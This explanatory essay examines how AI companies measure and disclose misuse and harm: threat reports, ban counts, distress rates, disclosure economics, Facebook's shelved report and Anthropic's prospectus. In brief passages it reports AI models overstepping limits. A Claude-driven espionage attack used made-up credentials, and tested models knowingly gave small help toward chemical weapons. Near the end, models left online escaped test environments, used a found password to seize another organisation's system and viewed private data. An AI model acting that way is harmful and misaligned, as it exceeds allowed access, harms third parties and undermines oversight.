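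The charge that threat reports advertise a model's power fits some reports better than others. Anthropic's account of an attack that Claude mostly carried out by itself makes Claude sound formidable, though pure advertising would have left out the credentials that Claude made up. OpenAI's reports on influence operations don't make ChatGPT sound powerful, because they describe comments that hardly anyone read. The reports more consistently advertise the company's vigilance. Every published case ends with the company stopping the abuse, because a company can't describe an operation it never noticed, but it could report how long the operations it did catch had gone unnoticed.

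Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a more serious accusation, that Anthropic was using "dubious studies" to frighten people into regulating open-source models out of existence. He told Chris Murphy, a US senator alarmed by the espionage report, that he was being manipulated by people seeking regulatory capture, meaning rules shaped to suit their own companies. The report recommends better detection, stronger safeguards and more sharing of information within the industry, but no restrictions on open models and no new laws. LeCun was also criticising a competitor, since Meta had released open models. Anthropic may still have hoped that the report would influence lawmakers, and Congress sent it an invitation within two weeks, but the attack was no less real for that.

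Alarming reports can be useful to security managers as well as AI companies. Forrester, which sells advice to these managers, suggests showing such disclosures to their boards to win larger budgets and protect jobs. A manager who does this may be right about the risk but has little reason to mention that the cases weren't typical.

### What threat reports leave out

Threat reports are about people a company can investigate and ban, which excludes much of the harm that chatbots can do to people. None of Anthropic's seven harm areas covers a user who becomes dependent on Claude or more distressed after talking to it. OpenAI has published estimates of how many ChatGPT users show signs of mental distress, but separately from its threat reports. The separation makes sense because a person in distress isn't an attacker, but someone who reads only threat reports may think of harm from AI as something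 that spies and criminals do to other people.

Threat reports cover harassment mainly when an organised operation is behind it. OpenAI's June report includes attempts to insult Chinese dissidents because the operators seemed to be working in the interests of the Chinese state. A man who has a chatbot write fifty abusive messages to his former wife has no network to expose and no foreign sponsor. A company might ban his account along with millions of others, but his case would be unlikely to meet a standard of "most notable and novel" because such harassment is ordinary.

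The sexualised images that Grok produced were a very large case of this problem. Many people each made a few, using a feature xAI had given them. A threat report about one group of those users would have left out most of the harm, and could have made the group seem to be the problem instead of the feature.

A company's own rules also limit what its threat reports cover. If those rules let a gambling firm write advertisements with a model, the company has no reason to investigate, even if the advertisements do more damage than a failed propaganda campaign. The reports leave out harmful mistakes by the model too. When a chatbot tells someone with a medical emergency to wait until morning, there is no account to ban because nobody has misused it.

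## Whether benefits and misuse can be compared

Anthropic publishes numbers on both ordinary use and misuse of Claude, but people outside the company cannot use them to calculate the ratio between the two. It reports ordinary use as shares of a sample. For example, it found that about 40% of conversations on Claude.ai in one week of December 2025 involved software development. It reports misuse mostly as selected cases or totals of banned accounts, without a denominator for either. OpenAI similarly reports shares of messages in Signals and case studies of misuse in its threat reports.

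A lack of tools doesn't explain why Anthropic reported occupational use as shares of conversations but misuse as case studies. In its March 2025 threat report, *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025), Anthropic said its investigators had used the Insights tool to look for patterns of misuse in large volumes of conversations. It was already using the same tool to calculate the share of conversations related to each occupation. Anthropic published four case studies from the search for misuse, including one about an operator who ran more than 100 fake social media accounts for paying clients.

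Anthropic described the four cases as "representative of broader patterns" on its systems, but also said it chose them because they "clearly illustrate emerging trends". A case that illustrates something new is likely to be unusual, and so less likely to be representative. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic instead presented its cases as the most notable and novel ones. In three of the four cases from March 2025, the company had not confirmed that the person succeeded in harming anyone. Case studies therefore have the same limit as usage studies, which record what people asked for but not what resulted.

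### The study of 832 banned accounts

Anthropic's most detailed statistics on serious misuse come from its study of hackers. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, examined 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarized what each user had done and matched the techniques to the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue, which produced 13,873 observations. Users of 560 accounts (67.3%) had Claude help them write malware. Only 54 accounts (6.5%) were used for lateral movement, which means working through a network after breaking into it.

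The denominator for these percentages is 832 accounts, which Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) describes as "just a subset" of those the company banned. Guru and colleagues kept the accounts for which they had enough detail to identify the techniques. An account used to write malware with Claude provides much more detail, because the code is in the transcript, than one Anthropic banned after a few vague questions about stolen passwords.

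Suppose Anthropic had banned 5,000 accounts for cyber abuse that year, and 1,000 of them belonged to people who had written malware. The true share would be 20%. But if 560 of those 1,000 accounts contained enough detail to study, and only 272 of the other 4,000 did, the study would still report 67.3%. The real selection may have been much milder than this, but the published figures don't show how strong it was. The 67.3% therefore describes these 832 accounts and is a poor guide to other hackers on Claude, let alone to Claude's users in general.

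Comparisons within the group are more reliable. Malware writing was about ten times as common as lateral movement, and the selection would have to be very lopsided to reverse that order. The attackers Anthropic caught and studied therefore seem to have used Claude mostly to prepare attacks, though attackers it didn't notice may behave differently.

Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the threat the user posed, Claude's contribution, and the actual or potential impact. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second. They also saw a shift towards work inside networks that attackers had already broken into, which fits the idea that attackers are using AI more dangerously. They acknowledge, however, that better detection may have contributed to the increase.

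A share can also rise because the rest of the group shrinks. If 175 accounts had scored medium or above in each half of the year, while the number of low-risk accounts in the study fell from about 350 to about 140, the share would have risen by nearly as much with no increase in dangerous attackers. Guru and colleagues also conclude that "the number of actors using AI for cyber operations is growing". A rising share among accounts selected for their detail can't establish that, though it may well be true.

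### Totals of banned accounts

The latest total from Anthropic (2026) is 11.4 million banned accounts for January to June 2026, about 13,700 times the 832 in the study. That period overlaps with the study's by less than three months, so the second half of 2025 is a fairer comparison. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in those six months. Even if all 832 were among them, they would make up fewer than one in 1,700.

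That ratio can't show how rare hackers are among the people Anthropic bans. Guru and colleagues left out an unknown number of hackers, and the total also includes bans for other reasons, such as signing up from a location Anthropic doesn't support.

Ban totals have also changed in ways that misuse probably did not. Anthropic (2025) reported 1.1 million bans for the second half of 2024 and 690,000 for the following six months.

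| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Appeals per 100 bans |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 3.3 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 5.1 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 3.6 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 3.5 |

Anthropic's bans fell by more than a third in early 2025 and then grew sixteenfold within a year, but these changes may not reflect changes in misuse. In August 2025, the company described bans as a response to breaches of its Usage Policy, which covers what people may do with Claude. By January 2026, its description also included breaches of its terms of service and of its rules on supported regions. Anthropic may have started to count more kinds of ban, or it may only have described the same count more fully.

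Bans can double while misuse stays the same. In an invented example, people misuse 100,000 accounts at Tern, a chatbot company, in each half of the year. From January to June, Tern's software detects one in five of these accounts, and Tern bans 20,000. Its engineers then improve the software, which detects two in five from July to December, so Tern bans 40,000. Tern's users are safer in the second half, because the number of misused accounts left unbanned falls from 80,000 to 60,000.

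Ban counts can also mislead in the other direction, by staying flat while misuse rises. If misuse had doubled to 200,000 accounts while the software's catch rate halved to one in ten, Tern would have banned 20,000 accounts in both periods.

In general, let N be the number of accounts, m the share that people misuse, d the share of misused accounts that the company catches, and f the share of innocent accounts that it bans by mistake. Then:

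bans = N × m × d + N × (1 − m) × f

When a company publishes only the number of bans, readers are missing four facts, including how often it bans innocent accounts. That rate can matter a great deal when misuse is rare. If Tern's improved software also bans one innocent account in a thousand, that adds 9,900 bans, and about a fifth of the people Tern bans will have done nothing wrong.

Appeals provide limited evidence about mistaken bans. Anthropic overturned 1,700 of 52,000 appealed bans in the second half of 2025, or about 3%, and 42,000 of 398,000 in the first half of 2026, or nearly 11%. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 treated that half-year's 11.4 million bans as a sign of reckless enforcement in *离谱，Claude半年封杀1140万账号！申诉后仅4.2万翻案* (2026), whose headline begins "Outrageous". It argued that most people who bother to appeal must be heavy users and developers who depend on Claude for work.

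The outlet offers little evidence for that, though the question about mistakes is fair. If every innocent person appealed and won, Anthropic made 42,000 mistakes, or about 0.4% of its bans. If Anthropic was wrong about people who didn't appeal as often as it was about those who did, it made about 1.2 million. The second figure is probably too high, because people who know they broke the rules or run thousands of throwaway accounts have less reason to appeal. The range is still wide enough that either a developer's anger or a safety team's satisfaction could be justified.

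Anthropic explains one of its other totals better. In the first half of 2026, it sent 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house for suspected child sexual abuse. It says that 12,614 of them came from matching uploads against known images and 2,018 from a classifier that detects new ones. This breakdown lets readers see how much of the total depends on each of these methods. Readers still can't compare the total directly with the 5,005 that Anthropic gave for the previous six months, because that figure counted pieces of content rather than reports.

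### Why rare harms are hard to measure

A company could avoid the problems with bans by measuring misuse the way it measures coding, using a model to label a random sample of conversations. But labelling errors already make the smallest percentages in a usage study doubtful, and when a harm is rare, they can outnumber the real cases.

Suppose a model checks a million conversations for requests to write malware, and 100 of them contain one. It flags 90% of the real requests and wrongly flags 1% of the other conversations. That makes 90 correct flags and 9,999 false ones, so the company measures malware requests at about 1% of conversations when the true share is 0.01%. Now suppose 400,000 of the conversations are about software, and the model identifies them with the same error rates. It flags 360,000 of them and 6,000 others, so the company reports 36.6% instead of 40%. A model with these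 error rates is accurate enough for a chart of everyday use, even though it overstates malware requests about a hundredfold.

This is a legitimate reason for a company to publish the share of coding but hesitate to publish the share of malware. The usual remedy is to have people check some of the flagged conversations and correct the estimate. But if reviewers checked 500 conversations flagged for malware, they would expect to find only four or five real requests, so the correction would be rough. They would also have to read private conversations, nearly all of them innocent.

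Insights also has problems measuring harm. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), published in August, includes guidance on how to read the tool's clusters. If a researcher asks Claude to name a fault in every conversation without letting it answer that there was none, Claude will find something, however small, and the software will then file an ordinary conversation under a description of a problem. Anthropic compares this to asking for each user's attitude to running. Claude might decide that someone who wants book recommendations dislikes running, because reading is sedentary. The company removed one question from an Oxford team's results because it strongly suspected that bad phrasing had produced misleading clusters.

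The prompt for naming clusters also slightly favours names that clearly describe harmful behaviour. Anthropic designed it this way to reveal real harms, accepting some false alarms. Claude's own habits strengthen the effect. It may describe legal guidance as "uncredentialed legal advice", or a correct answer without caveats as "overconfidence". The name also tends to reflect the most worrying conversations in a cluster, so a typical conversation may be milder than the name suggests.

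Cluster sizes are unreliable too. If Claude words the same behaviour in several ways, the software may split it across clusters. Two runs on identical data will also divide the conversations differently. About 10% of Claude.ai conversations cover several topics, but each one goes into a single cluster. The accuracy figures that Tamkin and colleagues published in 2024 don't help here, because they cover only how well Insights identified topics, not how well it judged Claude's behaviour or users' emotions.

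Anthropic concludes that the clusters can't support strong claims about how common different harms are. A critic who finds an alarmingly named cluster of 3,000 conversations in Anthropic's released data has good reason to look further, but no basis for reporting that 3,000 conversations were harmful.

The guidance doesn't rule out measuring harm. To measure prevalence, Anthropic recommends using classifiers to sort conversations into fixed categories, then clustering the conversations to see what each category contains. A researcher can give such a classifier a "nothing notable" option and test it against human judgements. False alarms remain a problem, but the company can estimate their number and publish the estimate alongside the prevalence rate.

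### OpenAI's figures on distress

OpenAI published rates of this kind in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025). The company looked for signs that users were in a mental health crisis or had become unusually attached to ChatGPT. The last column of the table shows OpenAI's percentages multiplied by the 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had at the time.

| What OpenAI looked for | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week (calculated) |
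|---|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

Adding the rows together would count some people more than once, because one person can show more than one sign. The two percentages for suicide also use different definitions. OpenAI counted users only if they gave explicit signs of planning or intent, but it also counted messages with implicit signs or suicidal thoughts.

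OpenAI wrote that conversations of this sort are "extremely rare" and gave their frequency only in percentages. Raicu, who directs the internet ethics programme at Santa Clara University's Markkula Center, noted that OpenAI's chief executive had recently put the number of weekly users at 800 million. The Decoder multiplied the percentages by the number of users, and the Australian Psychological Society reported the same data under a headline about one million users in mental distress.

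The number of users in possible crisis each week can be accurately reported as seven in 10,000, which seems small, or as 560,000 people, which is the population of a fair-sized city. The rate is more useful for judging how typical such conversations are, and the number of people for deciding how many crisis counsellors to hire. A reader who sees only one of these figures will probably misjudge the other. Multiplying the weekly figure by 52 could overstate how many people are affected in a year, because many of the same people may appear week after week.

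OpenAI gave only percentages for distress, but its report three months later on health care, a use it was promoting, gave both percentages and numbers of people.

The figures measure distress among users, not harm that ChatGPT caused. Some people in any large population are experiencing psychosis or thinking about suicide, as OpenAI points out, and some of them will talk to a chatbot. Neither a high rate nor a low one can therefore show whether ChatGPT makes things worse. To find that out, researchers would need to compare its users with similar people who don't use it, or follow the same people over time.

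OpenAI's figures show roughly how many people in distress turned to ChatGPT, but not how often it answered them badly, which would be a more direct measure of ChatGPT's part. OpenAI reports that an update cut the rate of unsatisfactory answers in conversations about psychosis, mania and similar problems by an estimated 65%, but doesn't give the rate before or after. A 65% cut could take it from 40% to 14%, or from 2% to 0.7%. On a set of deliberately difficult test conversations, OpenAI does report that the new model's answers were satisfactory 92% of the time, but it warns that error rates on such tests don't represent ordinary use.

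OpenAI acknowledges that its figures are uncertain. It accepts some false positives to avoid missing too many real cases, and compares the problem to testing for a rare disease, where even an accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. It also warns that later measurements may not be comparable. Publishing uncertain figures was still better than publishing none. Six months later, the health news site STAT was still relying on them in an article excerpted in Information for Practice's *Voice-first chatbots will exacerbate AI’s mental health threat* (2026), though it cautioned that they might be imprecise.

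### A share of revenue

Anthropic published one unusually broad measure of rule-breaking in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a document for investors that it filed on October 26, ahead of its stock market listing. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026), the company estimated that customers who broke its rules brought in 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

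The 5% to 7% of revenue that came from customers Anthropic flagged is far above the 0.002% of American conversations it found to break its election rules, but the two figures don't conflict. The election figure covers one narrow kind of abuse and counts every conversation equally. In a share of revenue, one business with a huge bill can outweigh thousands of ordinary subscribers, so the revenue figure doesn't mean that one conversation in 20 is malicious. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026) explains that the figure also includes customers who broke Anthropic's commercial terms, some of whom may have harmed nobody but Anthropic.

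### Harm and ordinary use in the same sample

The closest thing to a fair comparison comes from a study of how conversations with Claude may affect users. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from between December 12 and 19, 2025. It defines people as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't really their own, or their actions go against their values. For example, someone might ask whether their partner is manipulative, and Claude might confirm it without question and draft an angry message for them to send.

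A transcript seldom shows what the person did next, so the researchers mainly measured whether a conversation was of a kind that could have these effects. One Claude model screened out conversations where the effects were hardly relevant, such as purely technical ones. It also removed those in which the user showed malicious intent, so the study covers possible harm to users but not harm by them. A stronger Claude model then rated the potential for these effects in each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe.

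Severe potential to distort someone's view of reality appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). The rate was about one in 2,100 for value judgements and one in 6,000 for actions. Mild cases were far more common, at one in 50 to one in 70 for each type. In their abstract, Sharma and colleagues reported the severe cases, as "fewer than one in a thousand", but someone with a different purpose could have used the same data to lead with one in 50.

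The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user who regretted sending a message that Claude had written. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%. They think both figures are probably too low, since someone who regrets following Claude's advice may never return to say so.

The ratings have been tested, but not very strictly. More than 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's. On a scale with four levels, two people choosing at random would come that close about 62% of the time, and a conversation the model rated moderate and a human rated severe would count as a match. The boundary between moderate and severe matters because moderate potential to distort reality was about five times as common as severe. If a tenth of the moderate conversations belonged in the severe group, the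 severe rate would rise by about half.

Sharma and colleagues converted their own percentage into a count, which OpenAI had left to others. They assumed a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, a figure they call conservative because ChatGPT has over 800 million weekly users. They estimated that about 76,000 of those daily conversations would have severe potential to distort reality, which comes to more than half a million a week. Anthropic knows Claude's own traffic and could have used it instead. Because it didn't, readers have a rate for Claude but no count.

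Because the sample was random, it also allows a comparison that threat reports can't support. Software development came up in about 40% of the conversations, or roughly 500 for each conversation with severe potential to distort reality. Both figures count conversations from the same product in the same week.

Even so, 500 to one is a ratio of frequencies, not a ratio of good to harm. A conversation about software may save someone an afternoon or leave them with a bug they don't notice. In some of the worst conversations, people appear to have ended relationships or lost money after Claude endorsed a conspiracy theory. There is no common measure for fixed bugs and broken relationships, so people who agree on every figure may still disagree about whether the benefits justify the harms.

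Asking users whether a conversation helped them doesn't solve this. Sharma and colleagues also studied conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down, and found that those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got more approval than average. Approval fell below average when there were signs that people had acted on Claude's words against their own values, but people who seemed to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them still gave Claude good ratings. A company that measured benefit by satisfaction would count those conversations as beneficial.

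## Whether company interests decide what is published

AI companies have some good reasons for publishing little about harm, including the difficulty of measuring it, but they also want to look safe and useful. Since the early 1980s, economists have studied how that kind of interest affects disclosure. One of their first results was that, under certain conditions, a company gains nothing by hiding bad news.

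### When silence gives a company away

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this argument, now called unravelling, in 1981. Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* includes a model of a salesman who decides what to tell buyers about a product. The buyers expect anything the salesman withholds to be unfavourable, so withholding it doesn't help him.

Imagine five chatbot companies. At the first, 1% of conversations are harmful, at the second 2%, and so on up to 5%. Each company knows its own rate and can prove it to the public for free. Readers know the five rates but not which company has which, so they assume that a silent company has the average rate of all the silent companies.

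| Companies still silent | Rate that readers assume | Companies that gain by publishing |
|---|---|---|
| 1%, 2%, 3%, 4%, 5% | 3% | 1% and 2% |
| 3%, 4%, 5% | 4% | 3% |
| 4%, 5% | 4.5% | 4% |
| 5% | 5% | None |

The company at 5% never publishes, but by then readers have worked out its rate anyway.

In practice, AI companies leave out many figures, and few readers respond by assuming the worst. Economists soon found conditions under which companies do benefit from hiding bad news, and usage data meet several of them.

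Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that the argument fails if readers can't tell whether a company has the information. Take ten companies, two at each rate from 1% to 5%, where one company in each pair has measured its rate and the other hasn't. The five that haven't measured have nothing to publish. Of the five that have, those at 1%, 2% and 3% publish, while those at 4% and 5% stay silent. The seven silent companies have an average rate of about 3.4%, which is what readers will assume for each of them. The company that knows its rate is 4% therefore looks better if it stays silent, because readers can't distinguish it from the companies that never measured. If nine companies in ten had measured, readers would assume about 4.3% for a silent one, and a company that knew its rate was 4% would do better to publish.

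Outsiders know that OpenAI has its users' conversations, but not whether anyone there has counted the erotic stories in them. Anthropic would find it harder to claim ignorance, since it has described using its Insights tool to search for misuse. In Dye's model, chance decides who has the information, but an AI company chooses what to measure. If it expects an awkward number, it can avoid measuring it and then truthfully say that it has no figure.

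Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that companies may also stay silent because publishing itself harms them. In the example of the five companies that all know their rates, suppose that publishing harms each company as much as looking 1.2 percentage points worse would. The companies at 1% and 2% still publish. If the company at 3% published, it would suffer as though readers believed its rate was 4.2%. If it stays silent along with the two worse companies, readers assume its rate is 4%, the average of the three. It therefore stays silent even though its rate is average, and a reader who suspected something terrible would be wrong.

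For an AI company, the risk of publishing usage data depends on the subject. A detailed figure on malware might help an attacker, and a figure on suicidal users might help a plaintiff, but the share of conversations about recipes would help neither. Even a company with no wish to mislead anyone would therefore publish more about recipes than about malware, so uneven disclosure alone doesn't show bad faith.

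Unravelling also depends on firms being able to prove what they disclose. Smith explains in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* that in these models whatever a firm discloses is true, for example because an auditor has certified it. Readers can't check an AI company's figures against its logs, so a company with a low rate of harm gets less credit for publishing that rate.

Readers must also agree on which results are good news. When Anthropic classed 43% of work conversations as automation in 2025, an employer looking for savings might have hoped for a higher figure and a trade union for a lower one. It isn't obvious whether Anthropic would have wanted the figure to look higher or lower.

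Some organisations stay silent because they already have a good reputation. A 2018 post on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog cites research in which the top business schools were the least likely to disclose their rankings and mid-ranked schools the most likely. Similarly, restaurants with the best hygiene ratings didn't display them, while those rated slightly lower did so to stand out from worse ones. A respected AI company could be silent for the same reason, though this is harder to believe when journalists are already asking about a particular harm.

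### The dispute over OpenAI's economic research

Employees sometimes reveal what a company knows but doesn't publish. In December 2025, WIRED reported that OpenAI had become hesitant to publish research on AI's negative effects on the economy, citing four anonymous people close to the matter. According to the story's opening, quoted in beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*, the change contributed to at least two departures from the economic research team.

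Tom Cunningham, one of those who left, was a co-author of OpenAI's main usage study, *How People Use ChatGPT*. Cunningham left in September 2025, the month the study came out. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*, Cunningham's farewell message described a tension between doing serious research and serving as a "de facto advocacy arm" for OpenAI.

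OpenAI replied that it had hired a chief economist and widened the team's scope to include AI's uses, benefits and effects on society, according to Briefly's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*. It also said its economists still publish rigorous analysis, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Faces Scrutiny Over Economic Research as Departures Highlight Publishing Limits*.

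The economists had already moved within the company. In October 2024, Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI was disbanding its AGI Readiness team, which had advised on how prepared OpenAI and the world were for much more capable AI. The economists had been part of that team. Moving them could easily have both given them more resources, as OpenAI's reply suggests, and put them closer to people with a message to promote.

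The accusation deserves some weight because four people gave WIRED similar accounts, and Cunningham made the complaint in writing to colleagues who knew the team's work. But people who leave a job in frustration may see a policy where there were only disagreements, and research managers everywhere turn down papers, sometimes because the papers aren't good enough. An outsider would need to see a sound study that OpenAI refused to release, and the reasons it gave, to choose between these explanations.

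OpenAI's reply doesn't really answer the accusation either. A company can hire more economists, let them study more subjects and still be reluctant to publish results it dislikes. OpenAI could have given a better answer by listing the economic studies its staff had completed over the previous two years and showing which ones it had made public.

Soon after Cunningham left, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, sent a memo about "hard subjects". According to Briefly's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth*, Kwon wrote that OpenAI should "build solutions" and not only publish research on them. This is a reasonable request, since a company can change its product and a university economist can't. But if OpenAI used this standard to decide what to publish, it would favour research on problems it knows how to fix. Engineers can retrain a model that gives bad advice,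 but they can't fix a translator's job loss that way, so research on job losses could go unpublished for a long time.

OpenAI's publications since then don't suggest a ban on unwelcome subjects. Its Signals series has shown a falling share of work requests on its consumer plans, a finding unlikely to help it sell to employers. In April 2026, the company published a study of jobs at risk from AI. The study is evidence against the most extreme accusation, that OpenAI would no longer let its economists write about harm to workers. It doesn't show whether OpenAI withheld anything earlier, or whether it would have published the study without the bad press in December.

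### Facebook's shelved report

The best-documented case of a technology company holding back a usage report comes from social media. On August 18, 2021, Facebook released its first report on the most widely viewed content in the United States, covering April to June. The most popular posts tended to be harmless, such as recipes and cute animals. Guy Rosen, Facebook's vice president of integrity, described the company's "long journey" to become "by far the most transparent platform on the internet".

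Two days later, The New York Times revealed that Facebook had prepared a similar report for January to March and decided not to publish it. In that quarter, the most viewed link was a news story suggesting that a COVID-19 vaccine might have been involved in a doctor's death. The story came from an ordinary newspaper, the South Florida Sun Sentinel. Facebook's problem was that so many people had seen it on Facebook during a vaccination campaign, not that someone had invented it.

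The newspaper had internal emails in which executives discussed the report. According to Qatar Tribune's *Facebook fearing public outcry shelved earlier report on popular posts*, a reprint of the Times story, the executives held it back because they worried it would make the company look bad. In a statement quoted in Madhyamam's *Fb shelved its report on 'most viewed posts'*, Facebook spokesperson Andy Stone said the company had known how much attention the report would get and had wanted to make "fixes to the system" first.

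Both explanations may be true, since a company could want to fix a system because its results are embarrassing. Even on Stone's account, Facebook waited to publish until it had a quarter with less embarrassing results. CJR's *Facebook "transparency report" turns out to be anything but* (2021) says the report looked like a coordinated response to Kevin Roose, a Times columnist who had been tracking popular posts on the site. If so, Facebook chose both when to start the series and which criticism to answer.

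Michigan Public reported that Facebook acknowledged on Saturday, the day after the Times story, that it had withheld the earlier report. Stone posted a link to the report that later expired, but Hendrix (2021) preserved a copy in *Document*.

These few days illustrate Dye's point about information that readers don't know exists. Until Friday, withholding the report did Facebook no harm, because nobody outside the company expected one. Once the public knew about it, keeping it secret would have suggested something even worse than the vaccine story, and Facebook released it within about a day. If Facebook had been publishing every quarter, a missing edition would have raised questions without a leak.

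The Facebook case shows that a company can mislead people with accurate figures by choosing which quarter to release. It doesn't show how often this happens, at Facebook or elsewhere. OpenAI's critics have described a similar reluctance to publish, but the public evidence for it is weaker because it consists of people's accounts of decisions, not a shelved document that anyone can read.

### Bad news that companies published themselves

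AI companies sometimes publish findings that embarrass them. OpenAI reported how many of its users showed signs of psychosis or suicidal planning. In a February 2026 risk assessment, Anthropic reported that two of its models, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, were easier to misuse in some settings where they operated a computer (Axios, *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns*, 2026). In some tests, the models knowingly gave small amounts of help towards developing chemical weapons.

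Anthropic also disclosed a gap in its safeguards. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes the review that followed. Claude checked everything people had typed during the affected period and flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's teams, and most of the rest came from exercises in which testers deliberately tried to get harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62 in full and found no clearly concerning misuse, although a handful could have served either harmless or harmful purposes.

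Anthropic could probably have closed the gap without telling anyone, and publishing it predictably led to an unfavorable headline. Its decision to publish is evidence against the view that companies release only what flatters them.

Published bad news is weaker evidence about what companies withhold. If one company makes four embarrassing discoveries and publishes all four, while another makes twenty and publishes four, the two look equally candid from outside. The second company may also have published its milder findings. In the example with ten companies, the company at 3% publishes a rate three times as high as the best company's, and only those at 4% and 5% hide theirs. The theory of selective disclosure therefore predicts that companies will publish some bad news, so a reader can't refute it by pointing to examples.

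Several of these disclosures also included reassuring information. OpenAI released its figures on distress alongside an update that it said had greatly improved ChatGPT's answers. Anthropic's review of the contractor chats found no clear case of misuse. The company also gave the total, which it had not done for its banned accounts, so readers can calculate that the 62 transcripts were about one in two million.

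Companies have a good reason to fix a weakness before publicising it, because publicity can help people exploit it. Security researchers often wait for the same reason. But that reason doesn't apply to a finding that ChatGPT makes some users lonelier or puts some workers out of work. If companies seldom publish such findings, it could be because they have found few, because they haven't looked, or because they have no remedy to announce. Outsiders can't tell which from the published examples, however many there are.

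### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic went public in November 2026. Before selling shares, it had to disclose the risks to its business to investors in a prospectus, and investors may be able to sue over a serious omission. Readers can compare how the company describes misuse in the prospectus and in its voluntary reports, which had a different audience.

The risk section of Anthropic's prospectus is much longer than those of Meta and SpaceX. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, puts it at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Meta. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counts 93 pages, compared with 38 for SpaceX.

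Anthropic described misuse in much broader terms for investors than it does in its threat reports. It warned investors that people could use its models for malware, phishing and attacks on infrastructure. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes a more general statement about AI, that "bad actors have already conducted high-profile cyberattacks" with its help. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report described particular groups and what they had done with Claude.

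The contrast is sharper for biological weapons. In September, Anthropic reported attempts to use its models for research that could have led to such weapons, according to WDBO, and Ortutay says the company had blocked them. Anthropic told investors that its most capable models had already shown abilities that "could provide meaningful assistance" to people developing chemical, biological or other dangerous weapons. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) also quotes the company describing its safeguards as "incomplete". Anthropic conceded that people had got around them before and might do so again.

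These statements are consistent, because Anthropic can block the attempts it detects and still have imperfect safeguards. But each serves a purpose for the company. Anthropic shows customers in the threat report that it caught someone, and warns investors in the prospectus that it might not next time. The warning makes it harder for investors to complain later that they weren't told.

A company therefore benefits from listing every danger it can think of in its prospectus, but not necessarily from measuring any of them. The threat report is a better source on how a group of spies used Claude than the prospectus, which shows what worries Anthropic's lawyers. The prospectus does include one important measurement, the share of revenue from customers who broke Anthropic's rules, which investors need because banning those customers reduces sales.

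The prospectus also covers dangerous behaviour that doesn't belong in a threat report because nobody misused the model. *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* (Almazora, 2026) reports that an error during security testing left four models connected to the internet. They broke out of their test environments and reached real computer systems in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. One model found a stored password, took control of another organisation's system and viewed a person's private data. Anthropic said it had informed everyone affected and found no evidence that the models were trying to escape human oversight.

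Lawsuits could make Anthropic more cautious about what it publishes. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, quotes the company's own warning that its public statements about AI's risks "may be used against us in litigation". This legal risk is the kind of disclosure cost Verrecchia described.

Anthropic also foresees claims for failure to warn, in which someone harmed by a product argues that its maker knew of a danger and didn't disclose it. Such claims, however, give a company a reason to disclose dangers, since it can defend itself by showing that it warned people. A general warning may serve that purpose better than a precise rate, which a plaintiff could use to show how much the company knew. Anthropic can't be sure how strong the pressure to disclose or withhold will be, because it is legally unsettled whether an AI system counts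 as a product or a service.

Commentators disagreed about how candid the prospectus was. Mills called it "unusually candid", while Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought Anthropic was "downplaying the danger quite a lot" to sound like a normal company. Mills is right that no ordinary prospectus mentions catastrophic risks to humanity, but Mowshowitz has a point about the mild wording. Anthropic writes that "concerns have been raised" about these risks inside the company and elsewhere, which avoids stating whether its leaders share them.

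Chakravorti objects that a prospectus covers AI's risks to shareholders but not its risks to everyone else. In Chakravorti's reading, Anthropic mentioned people's overreliance on AI only once, in passing, and didn't mention the loss of professional skills. The comparison uses Chakravorti's own register of AI harms, so the choice of what should have been included isn't neutral. Still, a company could easily leave these harms out of both kinds of document. For example, an accountant who relies on Claude and slowly forgets how to check a tax return hasn't misused it and is unlikely to sue Anthropic.

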